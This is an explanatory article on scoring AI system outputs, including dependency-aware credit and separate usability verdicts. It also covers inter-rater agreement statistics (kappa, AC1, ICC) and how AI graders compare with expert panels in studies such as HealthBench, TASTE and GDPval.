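| Dependencies ignored | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit after a failed prerequisite | 64.0 | 64.1 |
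| Discount by type of dependency | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Withholding all credit for later criteria when an earlier one failed did worse than ignoring dependencies. Lv and colleagues suspect that this strict rule removed deserved credit whenever the AI judge wrongly failed an early criterion. In 300 cases with human labels, where the prerequisite was met and the later credit should have counted, the strict rule kept only 23% of that credit and the discount kept 65%.

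Li and colleagues had more success with a strict rule, perhaps because software tests make fewer mistakes than an AI judge reading prose. A reward built mainly on Graph Credit raised the share of tasks solved 2.0 or 2.6 points more than a reward for tests passed did, depending on model size. Rewarding only complete solutions barely helped. The dependency rule can explain only part of the gain from Graph Credit, because that reward also included a bonus for solving the whole task, and training moved from simple tasks to complex ones, which added about a point by itself.

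A strict verdict is little use for training if the judge can't tell which attempts deserve to pass. Hao and colleagues trained models only on attempts that a judge found to meet every requirement, which raised one model's pass rate on an outside test of office automation from 14.3% to 18.3%. When the judge could only read a text summary of the files, and not open them or run checks, the pass rate after training was only 13.2%, lower than before training.

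### A skill score and a usability verdict

A panel that wants to know both what a system can do and whether its work is usable should report two results. The first is a skill score, which deducts credit for each error only once. The second is a verdict on whether the output is usable, and an output with a fatal error fails, however good its other parts are.

Output A should get a skill score of 4 out of 5, because its 10% overdose comes from one small slip in converting pounds. If the hospital's limit for this patient is 420 mg, it should also be judged "not usable", because the plan gives 440 mg. With a limit of 450 mg, the same plan might pass, and its skill score would still be 4.

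The score and the verdict can also differ when every calculation is right. A plan that stops the infusion only when systolic pressure falls below 40 can earn 5 out of 5, but a clinician asked for a separate verdict would reject it, provided she judges the plan as a whole and doesn't derive her verdict from the points.

A proof's score and the verdict on whether it is complete often rank systems differently. Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer give both for proofs of 51 published results. QED, a system in which several AI agents plan, write and check a proof, averaged 62.2 points and completed 9 proofs. A single model instructed to check its own work averaged slightly less, 60.9 points, but completed 14.

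A score that counts dependencies still needs a separate verdict on whether the whole task was solved. In the programming study, Kimi-K2.6 with the agent program Cline had the highest Graph Credit of all 16 combinations, at 57.2, and completely solved 37.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 with Cline had a lower Graph Credit, 50.8, but completely solved 48.7%.

The main objection to reporting both a score and a judgment of whether the output is usable is that people will quote whichever one suits them. A developer can advertise "4 out of 5" without mentioning that the output gave an overdose. The panel can make this harder by always printing the two results together with the reason for any failure, as in "4 out of 5, not usable, dose above the limit".

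A verdict also needs its own definition. "Usable" could mean that a nurse can follow the plan as it stands, or that a pharmacist could correct it in a minute. In Output C, the dose is right but the stated weight is wrong. If "usable" means usable without any correction, C should probably fail, since a nurse who recalculates the dose from 88 kg will get 440 mg. If the plan goes to a pharmacist first, it could pass.

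A halo effect is possible too, so raters should submit the skill score before the verdict, or different people should give the two results.

A verdict can also be wrong. Hao and colleagues describe a payroll task in which an AI judge passed an attempt on all 29 criteria. When they checked the files, they found that the attempt had withheld tax at 19.5% instead of the required 22%. In another task, a plan for charging electric vehicles met 41 of 44 criteria but supplied only 462 of the 612 kWh that one group of vehicles needed. The judge recognised that this plan was incomplete, although its score was 93%.

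### Fixing the rule before seeing results

As with adjudication, a panel that chooses its rule after seeing the results can pick the ranking it prefers. In the study by Guo and colleagues, a panel could put Gemini 3 Flash first by crediting every correct conclusion, or GPT-5.5 first by giving no credit for unsupported conclusions, without changing any of its judgments about the answers.

People who write scoring rules are most tempted to adjust them to suit the outputs when they have built one of the systems being scored. Miao and colleagues, who compared their own system with five others, report that they set the tasks and scoring criteria independently of their system and did not adjust them to its outputs.

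Before real scoring starts, the guide should specify:

- which parts depend on which
- whether a missing prerequisite counts as a wrong one
- how much credit a part keeps after an earlier mistake
- which errors make an output unusable, with limits such as 420 mg

If the pilot shows that the rule gives 1 out of 5 to a plan the clinicians would happily use, they can still change the rule.

Raters can judge each part's method and separately record whether its result is right for the real patient, leaving a program to apply the dependency rule and work out the credit. The panel can then publish the ranking under a second rule with almost no extra work, but the main result is still based on the rule it named beforehand.

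## How agreement between raters is calculated

Two standard agreement coefficients can give 0.29 and 0.91 for the same 100 pass-or-fail verdicts. Both values are correct, but the coefficients measure different things, so a panel has to decide what it wants to know before choosing one.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often do raters give the same score? |
| Cohen's kappa | How far do two raters exceed the agreement that chance would produce? |
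| Weighted kappa | How far do they exceed it if small disagreements count less than large ones? |
| Fleiss' kappa | How far do several raters exceed chance? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How far do raters exceed chance if some ratings are missing, or if the scores are ranks or measurements? |
| Gwet's AC1 | How far do raters exceed chance if only some of their ratings could be guesses? |
| Intraclass correlation | How much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between outputs? |

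All of these agreement measures have a maximum of 1 (or 100%). For the kappas and alpha, 0 means that raters agree no more often than chance would predict.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Suppose two clinicians each pass or fail the same 100 dosing plans. They both pass 90, both fail 2 and disagree on the other 8.

| | Rater 2 passes | Rater 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 passes | 90 | 4 | 94 |
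| Rater 1 fails | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 90 + 2 = 92 plans, so percent agreement is 92%. But two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the plans. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

> κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each clinician passes 94% of the plans. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the plans and both would fail 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%. Chance agreement is therefore 88.72%, and

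> κ = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0328 / 0.1128 = 0.29

Suppose instead that the clinicians both pass 46 plans, both fail 46 and again disagree on 8, with each passing 4 of those. They still agree on 92%, but each passes only half the plans. Chance agreement falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa rises to (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.84.

Kappa falls so far in the original table because failures are rare. Chance alone would produce almost 89% agreement, which leaves only about 11 points of possible improvement over chance, and the eight disagreements remove most of that. *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young* (2026), which tested a checklist for describing people's recovery stories, reports a more extreme case. When raters described the same stories twice, their answers on whether the narrator had visual difficulties matched 98.8%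 of the time, but kappa was 0.00. If every rating in both sets is the same, chance agreement is 100% and the formula gives 0 divided by 0, so kappa is undefined.

### Gwet's alternative

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement because it treats every rating as a possible guess. He assumes that raters guess only when they don't know the answer, and his coefficient, AC1, uses the ratings to estimate how often this happens. If raters guessed often, their guesses would spread over both categories, so a table in which 94% of verdicts are passes suggests that they rarely guessed.

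AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different value for chance agreement. Let p be the share of all verdicts that are passes. Gwet estimates the probability of a guess as 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when passes and failures are equally common and 0 when every verdict is the same. A guess agrees with the other verdict half the time, so

> pₑ = ½ × 4p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

For the 100 dosing plans, pₑ = 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.1128, and AC1 = (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.91. In the table with equal numbers of passes and failures, chance agreement is 0.5 for both coefficients, so AC1 and kappa are both 0.84. With q categories, pₑ is the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ) over all categories, divided by q − 1.

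Gwet also ran a simulation in which 95% of cases had the trait that raters were looking for. Each rater guessed by coin flip 5% of the time and was otherwise always right. On average, kappa came out 32% to 39% below the true value, whereas AC1 was less than 1% below it. This is good evidence for AC1 if real raters behave like the simulated ones.

Real raters may cut corners in another way, by failing a few plans at random without reading any. If two clinicians each fail 5 out of 100 plans this way, they will agree on about 90.5% of them. Kappa is then 0, which correctly reflects that they agree only by chance, but AC1 is 0.90.

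### Which coefficient to trust

*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports that almost all experts consider percent agreement the most flawed index because it does not correct for agreement by chance. These experts disagree about how to estimate chance agreement, and even about whether the estimate should depend on the number of categories, how unevenly raters use them or how hard the task is.

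In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, but kappa is slightly below 0. Gwet finds such a value hard to justify. However, all 118 agreements are positive. One rater classifies two people as negative and the other classifies five, but they never choose the same person. Agreement of 94.4% is high, so a kappa near 0 is misleading as a description of how often the raters agree. But the data contain no sign that these raters can find the negative cases, which matters if that is the purpose of the ratings.

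To test two automatic scoring rules in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) had three authors check whether AI models had answered questions correctly. All three rated the same 100 outputs.

| Raters | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 84.0% | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| A and C | 97.0% | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Rater B was probably too lenient with wrong answers. The check included outputs that both scoring rules had marked wrong. Rater A accepted 1 of 23 of these as correct, rater B accepted 12 of 27, and rater C accepted 0 of 26. Rater C also agreed with A on 14 of the 16 shared outputs where A and B disagreed. The low kappa was a useful sign of this problem, whereas the AC1 of 0.82 alone could suggest that A and B were doing equally good work.

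AI judges can also look better than they are when one category dominates. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026), an AI judge labelled 54 outputs from three models and matched Reynolds's own safety-risk labels 72.2% of the time. Giving every output the most common label would have matched 79.6%. The judge matched none of Reynolds's labels on the 11 outputs where Reynolds had recorded a risk. Kappa was still slightly positive, at 0.14, because it compares the judge with random guessing that uses each label as often as the judge did, which would match only about 68%.

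Another judge in the same study matched 77.8% of Reynolds's labels for task success, while giving every output the same label would have matched 66.7%. The judge never used the label "partial success", which Reynolds gave to 11 outputs. Reynolds wrote the test items and was the only person to label the outputs, so the comparison can't show who was right in each case, but this judge can't be used to count partial successes.

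Neither kappa nor AC1 is right for every purpose, so a panel should publish the full table, from which readers can calculate either. It should also report agreement on the rare category separately, because a hospital that wants to catch dangerous plans needs to know how often raters agree on failing verdicts. In the table of 100 dosing plans, the two clinicians gave 12 failing verdicts in total, and 4 of these (33%) matched the other clinician's verdict on the same plan. Of the 188 passing verdicts, 180 (96%) matched.

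If failures are very rare, the panel can add more failing outputs to the set that two people score. The measured agreement then applies to that set, not to ordinary outputs. In the check by Ariel and colleagues, for instance, three in four outputs were cases where the two scoring rules disagreed.

### Ordered scores

Kappa treats any two different scores as an equally serious disagreement, which makes little sense when one clinician gives a plan 4 out of 5 and another gives it either 3 or 1. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended the coefficient so that larger disagreements can count more:

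> weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Both disagreements are averages of weights. A quadratic weight, which is a common choice, is the squared distance between the two scores, so a gap of one level counts 1 and a gap of two levels counts 4.

The monitoring advice in the dosing plan can earn 0, half a point or 1 point. Suppose two clinicians score the same 100 plans, each giving 30 plans a score of 0, 40 plans half a point and 30 plans 1 point, and they agree on 80 plans. The table compares the results when all 20 disagreements are between neighbouring scores and when all 20 are between 0 and 1.

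| | All one level apart | All two levels apart |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Plain kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Observed disagreement (quadratic) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Expected disagreement (quadratic) | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.83 | 0.33 |

With linear weights, a gap of two levels counts as 2 instead of 4, and the coefficients would be 0.76 and 0.52. If a report gives only "weighted kappa", readers can't tell which weighting it used.

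### Several raters and missing ratings

With three raters, even percent agreement is ambiguous, because it can mean the share of items on which all three agree or the average agreement between pairs of raters. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had three people judge whether each of 108 chat messages was relevant to a policy discussion. All three agreed on 84.3% of the messages. When raters split two to one on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so the average agreement between pairs works out at 89.5%.

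Fleiss' kappa uses the agreement between pairs of raters. For chance agreement, it pools all the raters' verdicts, squares each category's share and adds up the squares. In the study by Li and colleagues it was 0.553. It requires only the number of raters who chose each category for each output, not their identities. Gwet notes that Fleiss built it from an older coefficient, Scott's pi, so despite its name it isn't an exact extension of Cohen's kappa. With two raters, the two kappas can differ slightly if one rater passes more outputs than the other.

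The standard version of Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every output, which many panels don't have. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* describes missing ratings as an important problem that the literature often overlooks. The usual solution is Krippendorff's alpha. Like weighted kappa, it is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it accepts any number of raters and uses every output that has at least two ratings. The analyst also chooses a measure of the distance between two scores to suit the scale. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the distance is 0 if the scores match and 1 if they differ, while for numerical scores it is usually the squared difference.

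Alpha suited the office-task audit by Liu and colleagues because only two of three raters scored each output. But it doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. For the 100 dosing plans, alpha is 0.29, the same as kappa after rounding. It also can't correct for raters who skip the hardest outputs, as the biologist in *BIABench* did with items that were unclear from the files. In such cases, alpha measures agreement only on the outputs that raters felt able to score.

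### The intraclass correlation

For scores on a longer scale, such as 0 to 10 or 16 to 80, panels usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC). It divides the variation in scores into three parts:

- V₀, real differences between outputs
- Vᵣ, differences in how harsh raters are overall
- Vₑ, everything else, such as slips and disagreements about particular outputs

The ICC for absolute agreement is the share that comes from the outputs:

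> ICC (absolute agreement) = V₀ / (V₀ + Vᵣ + Vₑ)

The ICC for consistency ignores how harsh each rater is:

> ICC (consistency) = V₀ / (V₀ + Vₑ)

Ana, the clinician who was 2 points too harsh on everything, scored four plans 6, 4, 5 and 3. Suppose a colleague scores the same plans 8, 6, 7 and 5. The colleague's score is always 2 points higher, so Vₑ is 0 and consistency is a perfect 1. The variance between plans is 1.67 and the variance between the two raters' averages (4.5 and 6.5) is 2, so absolute agreement is only 1.67 / (1.67 + 2) = 0.45.

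Consistency is enough if every rater scores every output and the panel only wants a ranking. The panel needs absolute agreement if different people score different outputs, or if a plan must score at least 6 to pass. With that pass mark, Ana would fail three of the four plans and her colleague would fail only one.

In *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians rated 100 AI answers with DISCERN, a questionnaire on the quality of health information scored from 16 to 80. The paper specifies that its intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.913 is for absolute agreement and a single clinician's score.

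An ICC can be low simply because the outputs are very similar. Li and colleagues compared an AI judge's scores with the combined scores of three people on how respectfully messages treated the groups affected by a policy. The scores matched exactly for 73.0% of the messages, but the ICC was 0.041 because most messages received the same score, leaving almost no variation between outputs. Kappa is lower for the same reason when failures are rare.

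### How more raters help

If a panel averages the scores of k raters, their individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability R of the average from the reliability r of a single rater:

> R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5, the average of three raters has a reliability of 3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75.

| Single rater | 2 raters | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
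|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Each additional rater improves the reliability of the panel's average score by less than the one before. If a single rater's reliability is 0.5, going from one rater to three adds 0.25, while going from five to ten adds only 0.08. If a single rater's reliability is 0.3, a better scoring guide might help more than a fourth or fifth expert.

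The formula can also convert the reliability of an average into that of a single rater. In the blood-count study by Ye and colleagues, the ICC for how clearly GPT-5's answers were written was 0.602 for the average of two physicians. For one physician, the equivalent is 0.602 / (2 − 0.602) = 0.43. Panels therefore have to report the figure that matches how they produce their final scores. If three clinicians each score a pilot set but only one scores each plan in the real test, the reliability of the three-person average doesn't apply to the test results.

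The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the raters are about equally good and that their errors are independent. If they all learned the same wrong rule in training, averaging more raters' scores won't remove the mistake.

### What "substantial agreement" means

Many papers translate coefficients into words. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the most common scale, by Landis and Koch:

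| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | poor |
| up to 0.20 | slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that these limits were arbitrary. No experiment showed that scores become safe to use at a kappa of 0.61. The labels also don't reflect how the scores will be used. A kappa of 0.65 could be fine for comparing the writing style of two systems but worrying for deciding which dosing plans are safe.

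The Landis and Koch labels are even less meaningful for other coefficients. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of a personality disorder showed "moderate" agreement by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" agreement by AC1 (0.757). For the 100 dosing plans, agreement would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore advises against using the labels for AC1.

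### Calculating agreement after discussion

A panel that calculates agreement after discussion can overstate it greatly. If the clinicians discuss their eight disputed plans and agree to pass two and fail four, they will both pass 92 plans, both fail 6 and split on 2. Agreement rises from 92% to 98%, and kappa from 0.29 to 0.85. The final verdicts may well be better, but the clinicians are no more likely to reach the same verdict independently. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by calculating agreement before they resolved any discrepancies.

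### Reporting only the total score

A total score can look fairly reliable even if raters barely agree on some of the criteria it includes. Li and colleagues added up seven scores for each message. The ICC between the AI judge and the human raters was 0.605 for the total, but ranged from 0.041 for respect towards groups to 0.674 for how well a message justified its claims. Someone who wanted to use the respect scores alone would need the ICC for that criterion.

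### Leaving out the confidence interval

A coefficient calculated from a small sample is uncertain, and much more so when failures are rare. Gwet's variance formulas give the kappa of 0.29 for the 100 dosing plans a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.65. That range includes both no agreement beyond chance and fairly good agreement, because kappa depends heavily on the 12 failing verdicts. When passes and failures are equally common, the kappa of 0.84 has a much narrower interval, from about 0.73 to 0.95.

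Zhong and colleagues report a kappa of 0.864, without a confidence interval, for agreement on whether answers showed where their information came from. The final scores imply that only 9 of the 100 answers earned a point. Kappa would be 0.864 if, for example, one clinician gave all nine a point and the other gave a point to only seven of them. One more such disagreement would lower it to 0.78.

A narrow interval doesn't always mean that an agreement score is reliable. Reynolds tested an AI judge on whether a model had refused a request and found a kappa of 0.79, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.79. Almost every output had the same label, so the result depended on only two refusals and hardly changed from one simulated sample to the next.

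The usual intervals also assume that the raters stay the same. In a second paper, *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008), Gwet points out that existing variance estimates accounted for the choice of subjects but not the choice of raters. An interval based on two clinicians and 100 plans shows how much the result might change with 100 other plans, but gives little indication of how much it might change with two other clinicians.

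### Counting dependent parts as independent

In the dosing plan, the dose, volume and rate depend on the weight. If one clinician accepts a weight of 79.8 kg and the other requires 80 kg, their scores differ on four of the plan's five parts under a withheld-credit rule, even though they disagree only about the weight.

Suppose the raters score 20 plans, disagree about the weight in two of them and agree on everything else. An analyst who treats the 20 × 5 = 100 part scores as separate observations finds eight disagreements and reports 92% agreement. The usual formula for a percentage gives a confidence interval of about 87% to 97%. But the 100 scores aren't independent, because all eight disagreements come from two disputes. The next 20 plans could easily contain no disputes or five.

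The remedy is to resample whole plans, a method known as a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 20 plans at random from the 20, allowing the same plan to come up more than once.
2. Keep all five part scores of each plan together.
3. Calculate agreement for this new set.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Agreement is 100% in a new set that contains none of the disputed plans and 80% in one where disputed plans come up five times. The resulting interval runs from 80% to 100%, about twice as wide as the one the analyst first reported. The same method works for kappa, AC1 and the ICC.

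Resampling gives a valid interval but leaves the estimate at 92%. Under a carry-forward rule, the same two disputes would affect only the weight, and agreement would be 98%. A panel can separate the raters' judgments from the rule's effect by having raters record whether each step is sound in itself, then calculating agreement on those judgments.

Dependence also arises when several AI systems answer the same questions. The 54 outputs in Reynolds's study came from three models answering 18 prompts, and a confusing prompt could cause disagreements about all three answers. Reynolds therefore resampled prompts, and the interval for the safety-risk kappa of 0.14 ran from −0.09 to 0.33. This interval is probably still too narrow, because the method tends to understate uncertainty with as few as 18 groups. The 100 answers about varicose veins likewise came from only 20 questions.

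### What a report should state

- how many outputs and raters there were, how many people scored each output and which ratings are missing
- whether the ratings come from before or after discussion
- the exact coefficient, including the weights for a weighted kappa, or the type of ICC (consistency or absolute agreement, one rater or the panel's average)
- percent agreement and the full table of ratings, or at least how often raters used each score
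- agreement on each criterion as well as on the total
- a 95% confidence interval, and whether the analysts resampled parts, outputs or tasks
- which rule the panel used for parts that depend on an earlier mistake

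## What agreement between experts shows

Close agreement between raters who score independently shows that people with similar training can apply the guide in the same way to similar outputs. This is *reliability*, and it means another round of scoring should give much the same results, but it doesn't show that the scores are valid.

Suppose three clinicians score 100 dosing plans using the same guide and agree on nearly all of them. The guide could still measure the wrong thing. If the drug's worst side effect is kidney damage, a plan can earn full credit for monitoring blood pressure and heart rate but miss the main danger. All three clinicians could also be wrong about a fact, such as how quickly the drug wears off. A panel at another hospital might disagree with them and require blood pressure readings every 15 minutes instead of every 30. And if all 100 plans were for adults, we can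 conclude little about plans for newborns.

Agreement puts an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose two clinicians pass or fail 100 plans, each plan has one right verdict, and they disagree on 20. Exactly one of them is wrong about each of those 20, so on average they are right at most 90% of the time. If they were also both wrong about all 80 plans they agree on, the average would be 10%. That is very unlikely for trained clinicians, but it can't be ruled out from the agreement figure alone.

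### What low agreement can mean

Low agreement has several possible causes, and a panel can test for each of them.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The guide is unclear | Ask each rater what the criterion means and compare the answers. |
| Information is missing | Add the fact to the task, collect new outputs and see whether agreement rises. |
| Raters are careless | Have them score some outputs twice and see whether they contradict themselves. |
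| The profession is divided | Bring in new raters and see whether they split in the same way, for the same reasons. |

Several causes can operate at once. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals that an AI system had written. Before any discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, which is hardly better than flipping a coin. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements, and a language model sorted the transcripts by cause:

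| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

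More careful reading could prevent the misreadings, and a clearer guide could settle how much each quality should count. The largest group of disagreements is harder to resolve, because two researchers may both understand the guide but expect different results from an experiment, and only running it can show who was right.

### Where physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the sources of disagreement in a much larger set of ratings. HealthBench tests AI answers to health questions. For part of it, 186 physicians judged whether answers met particular criteria. They made 60,896 judgments of 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion, and 94.1% of the cases have exactly two judgments.

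The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Overall, 77% of cases passed. Two people who each passed 77% of cases at random would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians agreed more often than they would have by chance, though not by a wide margin.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the verdicts into three parts:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
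| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share is small because few physicians were much more lenient or severe than the others. The criterion's share comes from answers meeting some criteria more often than others. Two physicians can agree that nearly every answer meets an easy criterion, so this share doesn't measure disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the method.

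#### What the remainder contains

It would be a mistake to read the 81.8% as a share of the disagreement. It is whatever general leniency and the choice of criterion can't explain, and it mixes at least three things:

- *Real differences between answers.* One answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, and both physicians notice.
- *Reactions to particular cases.* A physician who is lenient in general may be strict about chest pain, or may read one ambiguous sentence differently from a colleague.
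- *Chance.* The same physician might give a different verdict next week.

Borgohain and Mariathas describe the whole remainder as noise in the physicians' judgment, which probably overstates the noise. Their model has no separate term for the quality of each answer, so the remainder also includes differences in quality that both physicians recognised.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within cases is half the rate at which pairs of raters disagree, so about 0.22 / 2 = 0.11. General leniency accounts for 0.004 of this, which leaves about 0.106 for disagreements over particular cases. The other 0.042, a little over a quarter of the remainder, would be differences between answers on which the physicians agreed.

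No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can separate stable differences of opinion from chance, which could matter a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

#### Borderline answers

Physicians disagreed most about middling or poor answers. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of passing verdicts. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases where that share was below half, compared with 1.9% where it was above 94%.

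Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If two physicians judge a case and half of their verdicts are passes, they have disagreed by definition, while there is little room for disagreement when nearly all verdicts are passes. When Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality without the verdicts on the case in question, quality explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement instead of 8.3%. The effect was still clear, so physicians do seem to disagree more about borderline answers.

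#### Missing information and real uncertainty

In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the health questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Uncertainty is *reducible* when it comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and *irreducible* when medicine has no clear answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement in 8,526 cases with these labels.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
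|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

An odds ratio compares the odds of disagreement in two groups. The odds are 28.0 to 72.0, or 0.39, for reducible uncertainty and 13.2 to 86.8, or 0.15, for no uncertainty. The odds ratio is therefore about 2.55.

Physicians did not disagree more when medicine had no clear answer, possibly because they were judging a response rather than treating a patient. Two physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that a response should mention both.

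This comparison is observational, so the questions with missing information may also differ in other ways. The labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

#### What this implies for training and criteria

Correcting for how harshly each physician grades would have reduced disagreement in HealthBench very little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual pass rates, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Training could still help if it taught physicians how to judge particular kinds of answers, because disagreements over particular cases are much more common than disagreements caused by general harshness.

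The results also give little reason to look for a few bad criteria. Criteria with more value judgments in their wording produced more disagreement, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of it. But comparing the 34 criteria can't show what would happen if the experts rewrote all of them. If every criterion were equally vague, the comparison would not reveal the effect of that vagueness.

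Filling gaps in the questions looks more promising. In the dosing example, the panel did this when it added that nurses on the ward take readings by hand. But real patients leave out facts too, and a panel may want to know whether an AI system asks for them. In that case, the panel can keep the gap and write a criterion that specifies what the system should ask for.

Panels would also like to know in advance which outputs need a third rater. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion. Their best model scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is too weak to be useful.

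### Agreement as a yardstick for AI graders

Developers who want to replace experts with an AI grader often check whether the grader agrees with an expert as often as two experts agree with each other.

| Test | Expert with expert | AI with expert |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval: which work product is better | 71% | 66% |
| TASTE: which research proposal is better | 77% (estimate) | 60% (best model) |
| HealthBench: does the answer meet the criterion | 55% to 75% | 55% to 75% |

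For *GDPval*, OpenAI trained a model to compare work products the way experts do. Its agreement with experts was only five points below the experts' agreement with one another. OpenAI published the grader as a cheaper option but doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

The 77% agreement for TASTE covers only selected comparisons, and the researchers had agreed only 53% of the time at first. Baig and colleagues asked four researchers to score each group of proposals alone, discuss them in pairs and revise their scores. For the final test, they kept only comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They treated that researcher's preference as the right answer, checked it against scores from researchers who had not taken part in that person's discussions, and found 77% agreement over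 85 pairs.

The figure therefore applies to 92 selected comparisons, not to research proposals in general. Baig and colleagues had good reason to select them, since a test with nearly random labels can't measure anything. But the selection leaves out most of the hard decisions, on which experts might do little better than the models.

Claude Fable 5 matched the label 60% of the time at maximum reasoning effort, just above the range that guessing could produce with so few pairs. At low effort, it matched 48% of the time. No other model did clearly better than chance.

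The gap between models and researchers exists partly because the models focused on how well each proposal answered its question, which the guide told raters not to do. That part of the gap doesn't reflect poor judgment of research. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI scores were from expert scores, instead of how often they agreed. They tested five ways of using language models to grade student essays, biology answers, agents' attempts to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The simplest method, which puts the whole scoring guide into one prompt, worked best and reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared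 with their baseline graders.

Dev and colleagues treated the expert scores as correct, while warning that human graders make mistakes. Three biologists graded each biology answer, but only one graded each attempt to order DNA, so nobody could measure agreement on those attempts.

The best AI grader did about as well as people who were not experts, or better, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Three of these people graded the essays and three graded the biology answers. The result is a reason to use the AI grader in place of untrained graders, but it isn't evidence that the AI grader can replace biologists.

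### Why matching experts is not the same as being right

Suppose a panel of clinicians judges 100 dosing plans and is wrong about 10 of them because it doesn't know about a newly discovered drug interaction. Grader X makes the same 10 mistakes and 5 more. Grader Y knows about the interaction and makes 5 mistakes, all on plans the panel got right.

| | Agrees with the panel | Is right |
|---|---|---|
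| Grader X | 95 | 85 |
| Grader Y | 85 | 95 |

A developer who compares the graders with the panel will choose X, although Y is right more often, because accounting for the interaction lowers Y's agreement with the panel.

Graders may make the same errors because they use the same faulty guide or reference answer. An AI grader that learns from expert verdicts will also learn some of the experts' mistakes. Graders may also respond to the same irrelevant features. OpenAI removed model names from the files for *GDPval*, but experts may still have recognised some systems because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes. If an expert and an AI grader both favour a familiar style, they will agree more often without judging the work any better.

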